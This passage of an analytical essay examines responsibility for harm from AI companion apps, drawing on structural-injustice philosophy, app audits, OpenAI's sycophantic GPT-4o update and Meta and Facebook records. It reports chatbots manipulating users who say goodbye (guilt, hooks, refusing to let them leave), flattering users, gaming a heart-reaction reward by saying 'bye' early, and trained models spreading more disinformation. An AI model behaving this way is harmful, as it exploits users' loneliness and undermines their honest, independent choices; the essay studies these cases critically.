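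The woman with the companion app might be in a similar position. She moved to another city because the jobs in her field were there, and its council has cut the community centre's hours. An app store lists the highest-earning companions first, and investors compare companions by retention. Each party is doing what is normal for its position, and together they leave her at home with an app that earns more when she stays in.

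The philosopher Jonathan Wolff distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024). If everyone in a village burns fallen wood from the forest, the smoke may harm them all without anyone suffering an injustice. Wolff thinks a structural harm is more likely to be unjust when it falls on people who are already disadvantaged. This would be the case if AI companions isolated people who have few friends and can't afford therapy. A small loss spread evenly over adults who enjoy their apps might not be an injustice, but Wolff thinks there is strong reason to remedy structural harm in either case.

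### Blame and shared duties

Under what Young calls the liability model, people or companies are responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Those who apply the model look back at a finished event, such as a robbery, and identify the culprits, which tends to clear everybody else. They also take background conditions for granted. For example, a court that fined a company for its AI companion's jealous replies would not need to ask why users had so little else to do in the evening.

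In Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a duty to help change it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to them. This responsibility is forward-looking, so people can have it without being to blame. They share it and can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott will not change conditions in a brand's factories. Young also uses the model to question practices that people treat as normal, which in the companion market would include judging an app by its retention.

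A shared duty is of little use until people know how much of it is theirs. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Young's *Responsibility for Justice* gives four grounds for deciding each person's share: power over the process, privilege, interest in changing the process, and collective ability.

App stores have power, as do the large AI companies whose models smaller apps run on. Privilege concerns how easily someone can change their habits. An investor with stakes in fifty companies can accept lower retention at one of them more easily than a founder with three months of cash left can. Collective ability belongs to groups that can already mobilise people, such as parents' associations or the online communities where users compare their companions.

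The ground of interest is harder to accept because it gives a duty to the people who suffer the harm. Telling the woman that she is partly responsible for reforming the companion market sounds like blaming her. Young replies that blaming victims usually lets others off, but sharing a duty with them does not. Involving victims can also make reform more effective. Factory monitoring schemes that leave out the workers often fail, and companion users have read the jealous replies that most regulators have not seen. But the most isolated users have little power and few people to organise with, so their share of the duty should be small.

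Some philosophers think Young made liability too narrow. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald imagine ten people pushing a rock down a hill onto a car when any five could have done it. All ten can be liable, even though no single person's push was necessary. Barry and Macdonald would hold people liable for a harm they could reasonably have foreseen and could have avoided without great sacrifice, whether or not they intended it. They add that people may also have a responsibility to become able to find out what their actions lead to.

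If they are right, much of what looks like shared, blameless responsibility is ordinary fault. The incurious team could not use the market as an excuse, because it had a specific worry and an easy way to investigate it. The argument is less convincing when applied to a subscriber whose monthly fee helps fund the app, because she can't read the logs and her leaving would change very little. Young's model still seems useful for people in her position.

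### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

In another chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, the political theorist Maeve McKeown divides structural injustice into three classes. It is pure if nobody intended it, could have foreseen it or can remedy it. It is avoidable if people could foresee it and powerful parties could remedy it but do not. It is deliberate if powerful parties intend it, keep it going because they benefit from it, and could remedy it.

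Young's other main example is housing. Sandy, a single mother, comes close to homelessness after her landlord sells the building and she cannot find anywhere affordable within reach of her job. Young argues that this can happen without anyone wronging her. McKeown replies that governments know about such cases and have remedies. In US housing courts, lawyers represent 90% of landlords but only 10% of tenants, and a legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases. McKeown therefore classes housing deprivation as avoidable. She classes sweatshops as deliberate, because large clothing companies lobby and set weak standards to keep labour cheap. She doubts that there are any pure cases, though climate change may be one.

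The classes affect who is to blame. Young held that everyone connected to a structural injustice shares a responsibility that carries no blame. McKeown argues that this lets powerful parties escape blame, and that those who keep an injustice going, or fail to relieve it when they could, are morally responsible for it.

Young's own writing partly supports these critics. Young writes that executives of multinational retailers "rightly become indignant" when activists blame them for conditions in the factories. An executive whose company pushes suppliers' prices down until they cannot pay a legal wage hardly seems to deserve that sympathy. But Young also wants courts to punish managers who break labour law, blames governments that fail to enforce it, and presents the social connection model as an addition to liability. The objection is therefore weaker against Young's model itself than against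 a selective use of it, in which a company talks about shared responsibility but leaves out fault.

Jude Browne, also writing in the collection, partly defends Young by treating a harm as structural only if it can't be traced to somebody's fault. Ordinary liability covers the rest. On this reading, the jealous replies are probably not structural, because the company's logs could be used to link a particular reply to a particular cancelled dinner. The shortage of other companionship in the woman's life would be structural.

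### Selling companionship to lonely people

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) give a structural account of the companion market. They argue that as governments withdraw from mental health care and community services, companies sell a private product for a collective problem. Users want relief from loneliness, but companies need engagement and revenue, so a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

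Some who see the harm as structural describe three ways AI companions can hurt users without malicious intent. Users can become dependent on the app, and they can lose human contact. The company also controls the relationship, so it can change the companion's personality or charge for new features, while only the user can get hurt. When the maker of Replika briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Reddit forums felt they had to post suicide prevention information.

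Muldoon and Parke also reproduce Replika advertisements, which they read as targeting lonely men and people with childhood trauma. The advertisements show whom the company wanted as customers but not that it wanted them to stay lonely, since a company that hoped to cure loneliness would advertise to the same people. The theory also does not establish that companions prolong loneliness, and the three-week Replika trial found no significant effect on loneliness either way. Muldoon and Parke leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have different financial incentives, so their argument does not cover someone who grows attached to the chatbot they use at work.

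The strength of the incentive also depends on how an app earns money. A company that charges a flat subscription needs users to renew, but an extra hour of conversation earns it nothing and adds to its computing costs. With advertising, each extra hour would bring in more money. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising like that on social media could increase this fivefold. At those rates, a user who talks for an hour every evening would bring in about $55 a year instead of $11.

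If companions do isolate a substantial number of people, the harm seems to fit McKeown's avoidable class best. Companies can now foresee it, and they can test for jealous replies and remove them. To classify the harm as deliberate, a critic would need evidence that companies kept the replies because they isolated users, as the isolating team did.

Evidence would point towards the pure class if it showed that isolation was just as common among users of companions that never sulk and always encourage them to go out, simply because pleasant company is available at any hour. Removing jealous replies would then achieve little. But a government that could pay for community centres would have a partial remedy, so the case might not be pure. If good trials found that hardly anyone lost friends, none of the three classes would apply.

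Companies in the same market can also fall into different classes. The isolating team belongs in the deliberate class. The resigned team never wanted the isolation, so it goes in the avoidable class with the oblivious team. That is lenient on the resigned team, which has read the logs and knows what is happening. McKeown's classes are better for deciding whether an injustice can be remedied than for comparing the blame of those who failed to remedy it.

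### Many hands and learning machines

Even when a company could have prevented a harm, it can be hard to identify who within it was responsible. In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. Its software was faulty, but its designers had also left out hardware safeguards, and the manufacturer was slow to act on reports from hospitals.

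Andreas Matthias added a further difficulty in a 2004 article on machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it. If it keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that there may then be nobody we can fairly blame, and called this a responsibility gap. A companion company might use both arguments, pointing out that forty people worked on the app and none of them wrote the jealous replies.

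Neither argument removes the company's duties. Thompson thought officials remain answerable for their own contributions, however many others took part. Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care for software and strict liability for its producers, which would make them pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. A company can also reduce the problem in advance by naming one person who must approve each release after looking at its effects on users.

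Matthias's argument is strongest for particular outputs. Nobody could have predicted which reply would keep the woman at home on a given Friday. But the company could predict that a chatbot tuned for long conversations might prolong them in bad ways, just as someone who keeps a lion can expect trouble without knowing which visitor it will bite. Even where nobody is to blame, the duty to fix the app remains, because it never depended on blame.

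### Structural risk from AI

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought similar ideas into writing about AI policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts usually sorted risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back as well, at how AI changes the pressures on people and how those pressures affect the way people build and use AI. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

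Their best example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to have prevented the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

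Under these categories, the isolating team is a case of misuse and the oblivious team is a case of accident. A structural analyst would ask why four teams with such different attitudes all sold the same replies, and whether a fifth would too. Those questions concern causes and remedies, and answering them does not settle blame. The Uber engineers, for example, still switched off a brake. The word "structural" can obscure this. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about the same categories, Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

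*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies structural reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions could drift away from human interests without any AI seizing power or anyone planning it. The paper also argues that if AI systems produce much of what people watch and read, and serve as their friends and partners, competition may favour whatever holds attention, and people may adjust their expectations of one another to match.

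This argument is about where present trends could lead, so studies of today's users can support it only weakly. In the three-week trial, a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives. That result is consistent with the argument, but a culture-wide change would take much longer and involve many other causes.

### An experiment on competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI models to win over an audience makes them less honest. (Moloch is a nickname, from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, for competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value.) The researchers had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

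For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for several kinds of harmful content.

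The table shows the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
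| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media posts. The clear exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular. Some of the flagged content was fairly minor. One pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article gave "at least 78".

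El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Populism and misrepresentation rose again on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the effect depends partly on the audience. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested, where human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

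The experiment is better evidence about optimisation than about rivalry between companies. During training, each message competed with another from the same model, and nobody had to respond to a competitor's strategy. Still, the results for Llama suggest that refusing to train a model this way might lose a seller about six sales contests in every hundred.

It also suggests that the seller could filter out misleading pitches and still keep much of that gain. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches. Even if all of those won only because they were misleading, deception would explain at most 2.6 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the model beat an even split. GPT-4o may have missed some misleading pitches, though human checkers agreed with it in 18 of 20 sampled cases. Jealous replies may be harder to separate from what makes a companion engaging, and El and Zou did not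 test companions.

### Whether competition leaves companies a choice

Young takes seriously the argument that competition can prevent companies from behaving better. A clothing subcontractor close to insolvency may be unable to raise wages while its rivals pay less. The usual remedy is a legal minimum that binds them all, so that decent employers aren't undercut. A supplier can sometimes do something similar by refusing to allow a practice for any of its customers. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job, although they found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

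An invented example shows how to test the plea. Two companies sell AI companions that give jealous replies, and each company can keep or remove the replies. The table shows one company's yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps the replies | Rival removes the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the replies | $10 million | $12 million |
| Company removes the replies | $7 million | $9 million |

Whatever the rival does, removing the replies costs the company $3 million. But if a rule makes both companies remove them, each loses only $1 million, going from $10 million to $9 million. A company that would give up $2 million to stop isolating its users will therefore keep the replies when it acts alone, but support the rule. A company that would not give up even $1 million will keep the replies and oppose the rule.

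If a company says that competition forces it to keep the replies, its response to a proposed rule for all companies helps show whether that is true. It might have good reasons to object, for example if the rule is badly drafted or foreign rivals could ignore it. But if it opposes every version, competition is probably not why it keeps them.

The company in the example has a choice even without a rule, since it would still make $7 million. McKeown, following the sociologist Margaret Archer, argues that structures attach disadvantages to what people do without determining it. Real companies also behave differently under similar pressures. An audit of six apps found manipulative replies to goodbyes in all of them except Flourish, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update even though users in its tests had liked it.

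OpenAI could withstand disappointing some users, so on Young's ground of privilege, large companies have less excuse than small ones. A start-up with three months of cash has a better case for waiting until a rule also binds its rivals, but it could easily tell a regulator that it wants the rule.

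## What company records and app audits show about intent

A start-up that asks a regulator for a rule leaves some evidence of its attitude, but most companies leave much more in test results, staff messages and the behaviour of their products. This evidence can help show what people at a company wanted, and what they knew or could have found out by the time they made a decision. Outsiders can often use public material to work out what a company could have known, but they usually need willing insiders or court-ordered documents to learn what its staff wanted or knew.

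### Replies to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They used a language model to pose as a user on six apps and send a goodbye message after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these messages from each app and sorted them by hand.

On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, gave no manipulative replies.

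In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that between 11% and 20% of users, depending on the data, say goodbye before they close the app. This gives the company advance notice that they are about to leave, and De Freitas thinks a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use it.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics keep people talking. They asked 1,161 people to chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After a hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds.

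In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies or a neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows those ratings alongside the experiment's results and how often each tactic appeared in the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
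|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Suggestion that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing questions | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hook, such as "before you go" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

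(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

The hook kept people talking by making them curious, and the other tactics did so partly by making them angry, as when someone wrote back to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

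The hook did better than the neutral goodbye partly because a neutral goodbye needs no answer, whereas people had to write back to find out what Jessie's "one more thing" was. The experiment also measured an extra minute or so with an unfamiliar chatbot, which is much less serious than losing a friend.

But the table does offer a clue about intent. The hook kept people longest and did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit, so a designer who had seen these results and wanted to keep users would presumably choose it almost every time. Yet the apps tried to make users feel guilty more often than they used the hook, although guilt made people much keener to quit. This suggests that the designers had not tested what keeps customers, though they may still have wanted longer conversations and guessed badly about how to get them.

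### Scripts, training and imitation

De Freitas and colleagues think the result for Flourish supports their assumption that an app's purpose, wellness or retention, affects its behaviour. The result does show that a chatbot can let people leave, but Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in more than its purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, some of whom may be possessive because their role calls for it, which a wellness coach's role does not. Even if "design intent" explains the difference, a company can intend to keep its users without intending to make them feel guilty.

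If an app tells a departing user that it exists solely for her, no one can determine the cause from the reply alone. A developer may have written hidden instructions telling the chatbot to discourage goodbyes, or the company may have trained it on replies that people answered. The chatbot may also have learned the line from romantic fiction, or a user may have created a clingy character for others to talk to.

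The manipulative replies appeared after just four exchanges, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that the replies are part of the apps' default behaviour. They probably are, but they could appear that early whether they came from a script, a trained habit or imitation. The researchers leave open how the replies arise and whether the designers know how common they are.

Chai is a good test because its researchers published their method. The simplest version of the training described by Irvine and colleagues counted the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if it was a polite goodbye, because the user wrote nothing after it. In the Jessie experiment, at least 77% of people who got the neutral goodbye wrote nothing more, so Chai's rule would have marked most of those goodbyes as failures and favoured a hook that kept the user writing.

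Chai's chatbot also had plenty of material to imitate. Irvine and colleagues had found that ordinary conversational data made it bland, so they trained it on novels and other literature, which made its replies more captivating. Chai had the lowest rate of the five companion apps that used manipulative replies in the audit, although its training data and its stated wish to retain users both suggested it would do badly. The audit took place two years after the paper, and Chai may have changed its system completely by then. Even so, a company's openly stated wish to retain users was a poor guide to how often its app manipulated them.

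The Chai paper also gives companies a reason not to reward conversation length alone. A scoring model that predicted whether the user would keep talking lengthened conversations by 24% and raised 30-day retention by 12%. Another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking the app to rewrite it. That model lengthened conversations by only 4% but raised retention by 25%. Combining the two raised retention the most, by 30%.

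The paper treats keeping users engaged as the purpose of a social chatbot, so that part of Chai's intent is clear. Nothing in it suggests that anyone at Chai wanted users to be lonely, but it doesn't show what the researchers would have done if they had found a problem.

Training can also produce a farewell habit that would be hard to predict from the company's aims. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its AI assistant partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can give a message. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It also started saying goodbye to people who had not said they were leaving, and the share of its replies containing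 "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye before chats had finished. Meta had picked a measure that correlated with people coming back, but an outside auditor who counted the goodbyes could easily have concluded that Meta wanted people to use the assistant less.

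The same problem affects more ambitious audits. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studies real conversations in which users of companion apps reveal that they are vulnerable. It applies inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains a system's behavior. This method is useful for comparing companies or checking whether one has improved, but the reward it finds may not be the one the chatbot's makers used. With Meta's chatbot, it might well have found a reward for ending conversations, when the chatbot was actually rewarded for hearts.

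An audit can still change what a company knows. Before De Freitas and colleagues published their results in 2025, a manager at one of the five apps might not have known how the app responded to users who said goodbye. That is much harder to believe now. A spokesperson for Replika told *Wired* that its companions let users log off easily and even encourage them to take breaks. That may describe what Replika intends, but it doesn't explain the 62 manipulative replies out of 200, which Replika could investigate by checking its own instructions and training data.

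Companies may also find it harder to stop using the hook than to stop using guilt. De Freitas pointed out in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing when a hook is manipulating them. Users who feel threatened or guilty may complain, and the company can learn from those complaints what is happening, but it may go a long time without receiving complaints about the hook.

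### What OpenAI knew before the April 2025 update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case. OpenAI published its own account, and the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Neither account is neutral, because OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake and some of the employees spoke anonymously.

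The warnings started well before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and some of its users depended on their companions to cope with depression and anxiety. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI employees argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Some thought it was too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be able to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

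Krueger, who has since left OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is strong evidence that someone at OpenAI expected harm of this general kind, but weaker evidence about the people who approved the 2025 update, who may never have read the old memos. Krueger also tested only for harmful advice and people's reliance on it, not for the loss of friends.

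In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders at the company received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. That month, OpenAI and MIT published the 981-person trial in which the heaviest users ended up lonelier.

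The engineers working on the April update built many versions of GPT-4o and tested the best few on users. Part of the training used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. One version, called HH internally, did best in the A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too keen to keep conversations going and flattered people too much. Three employees told reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

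OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. If the three employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the exact fault before the release. OpenAI's account, if complete, means they had only a general sense that something was wrong. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The Slack messages would probably settle this, since they would have dates and a list of who could read them.

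OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately mocked it, and one got a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to lose touch with other people. The company wanted a model that people liked and returned to. It had a safety process, but the checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do, and the April problem came from the company's own training.

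### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, because its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Because OpenAI was already searching conversations for other dangers, it would find it hard to argue that it had no means of finding distress.

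Some of the signs were public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers built a monitoring method that processes posts in date order and flags topics that grow substantially. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected the growth in emotional posts by October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

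OpenAI might reply, with some fairness, that the researchers knew in 2026 which topics had turned out to matter, although the method picks out topics from the posts without anyone naming them in advance. Reddit users are also unusual, and a rise in posts about attachment doesn't show that anyone was worse off. Many of the people who wrote about therapy were grateful for it. The posts still gave OpenAI a reason to look at its own records, which were far better than anything on Reddit.

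This puts OpenAI somewhere between the incurious team and the oblivious one. It did some research, and some of its staff saw the problem, but the people who decided to launch the model gave more weight to how much users liked it.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, promised to test for sycophancy, and said it would block future launches over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. These actions suggest that it did not want to keep the flattery.

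But the version it restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG, which had come out in late March. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people. This time the company could not say that it had missed the problem. The choice resembles that of the resigned team, although knowing that a chatbot flatters people is different from knowing that it makes them lose friends.

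In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less flattering and better at challenging delusions. Many users were upset. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the #keep4o campaign, whose supporters called the new models cold and soulless, and reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 on a Reddit forum in the first week involved emotional attachment or support.

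It is hard to infer intent from OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o, because either of two reasons could have led to it. The company may have given in because attached users are valuable, or because losing a model they relied on was hurting them. A memo explaining the decision would be informative, especially if it mentioned only one of these reasons.

After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI also began to estimate how many users were at risk. Based on a sample of conversations, it put the share showing signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. This does not show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or that the attachment was harmful in every case, but OpenAI knew from then on that such users existed.

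That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to the whole company, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The 5% target for daily users shows only that the company wanted to grow, as nearly all companies do, and any of the four teams could have set the same one. Turley's remark about the safer version is more revealing because it suggests that managers knew safety and popularity could conflict. A fair judgment of them depends on how staff tried to meet the target. There is little to object to if they made ChatGPT faster or better at spreadsheets, but if they brought back some of the flattery to win users over, they did so knowing what had happened in April.

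OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told reporters that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Altman wrote in October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. The company now lets users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

People do return to useful things, so Wong's argument is partly reasonable. But users also returned to HH more often than to the other versions, and OpenAI had to withdraw it. After April, the company had its own evidence that a higher return rate could be a bad sign.

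### Facebook's change for friends and family

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing. He said the aim was to strengthen relationships, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that the new formula gave one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Angry posts attract many comments, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the formula was rewarding outrage. The Journal also reported that comments and original posts had been falling in 2017, which had worried staff. So the company had a commercial reason for the change as well as a benevolent one.

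Facebook disputed that the change was to blame for division, pointing out that partisan hostility in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The warnings were about anger and politics, and did not establish that friends had drifted apart. Nobody outside the company can test what would have happened in 2018 under the old formula.

If the researchers were right, the change shows how optimizing for a proxy can cause harm. Rewarding comments encourages arguments once people learn that starting one is the easiest way to get comments. The company may have made the original decision without ill will, since comments seem a sensible measure of meaningful contact. What it did after hearing from its researchers needs separate judgement. The Journal reported that in 2020 staff proposed to stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook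 did this for health and political topics, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it if that would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions, so the measure itself had become a reason not to fix the problem.

### Documents from the social media lawsuits

Lawsuits have since brought out more of Meta's records. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising the time people spent in the company's apps by double-digit percentages, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once given its teams such goals but had since changed its approach. The emails are good evidence that the company wanted more of people's time, but they don't show whether Zuckerberg thought the extra time would replace television, dinner with a friend, or something else.

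According to filings in a related case brought by US school districts, Meta worked on a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the research. The school districts accuse it of burying evidence of harm, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

Meta's explanation could be true. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have, and may report feeling better because they expect to. But even if the study was too weak to prove anything, it gave Meta a specific reason to suspect that its product was making some people lonelier, so whoever read the result was no longer in the position of the oblivious team.

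Documents from lawsuits also need careful reading. Plaintiffs' lawyers search huge numbers of pages for the most damaging lines, and one engineer's bitter joke can look like company policy to a jury. Companies publish the accounts that suit them. Some also teach their staff not to put awkward things in writing, so a lack of damaging documents may show only that people were careful.

### Evidence of purpose, knowledge and ignorance

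An investigator who could demand any records from the company behind the jealous companion might start with the chatbot's hidden instructions and training examples. If a developer had told it to sound hurt when users made plans, the jealousy would have been deliberate, but the instruction might still have been a clumsy attempt to make the character seem affectionate. To show that the company wanted to isolate users, the investigator would need evidence that it knew how the replies affected users' friendships and saw that effect as useful, such as a launch review that listed "fewer evenings out" among the benefits.

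An analyst's noticing a problem doesn't prove that the people who approved the release knew about it. An investigator would want to know who received the analysis, whether they opened it, and whether this was before or after they approved the release. Krueger's warning and the Slack channel about HH both raise these questions. A warning from 2020 can show that the company had reason to be careful, but a message sent to the person in charge the day before a launch is much stronger evidence of knowledge.

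Real ignorance is harder to document because it leaves few written records. The company's test plans would not mention friendships, and its complaint records would contain nothing about missed dinners. The best support for a claim of ignorance would be a quick response to the first complaint.

A company that chose not to look for harm may also have no record of it. That choice would show up in the proposals it rejected, the studies it stopped and the reasons people gave at the time. A company can have an honest reason to stop a study, such as a busy week or a weak method. But if it stops one because the method is weak and still wants to know the answer, it will usually try to run a better one.

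## Whether the law requires intent

Most legal claims by the woman in the hypothetical case would not require proof that anyone at the companion company wanted her isolated. US courts generally decide whether a company must compensate someone by looking at how it designed, tested and described its product. They consider the company's state of mind mainly when deciding whether to punish it.

### What each claim requires

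A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care and, if not, whether that failure caused the injury. A claim for defective design can succeed even against a careful manufacturer. In California, for example, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew about or could have discovered.

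State laws against unfair or deceptive practices let attorneys general sue over misleading claims, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant, are much harder to get.

| Claim | State of mind required | Teams at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None, if a reasonable company would have seen the danger | All four, though the oblivious team has the best defence |
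| Defective design | None | All four |
| Failure to warn | None, if the company could have discovered the danger | All four, once research on jealous companions is public |
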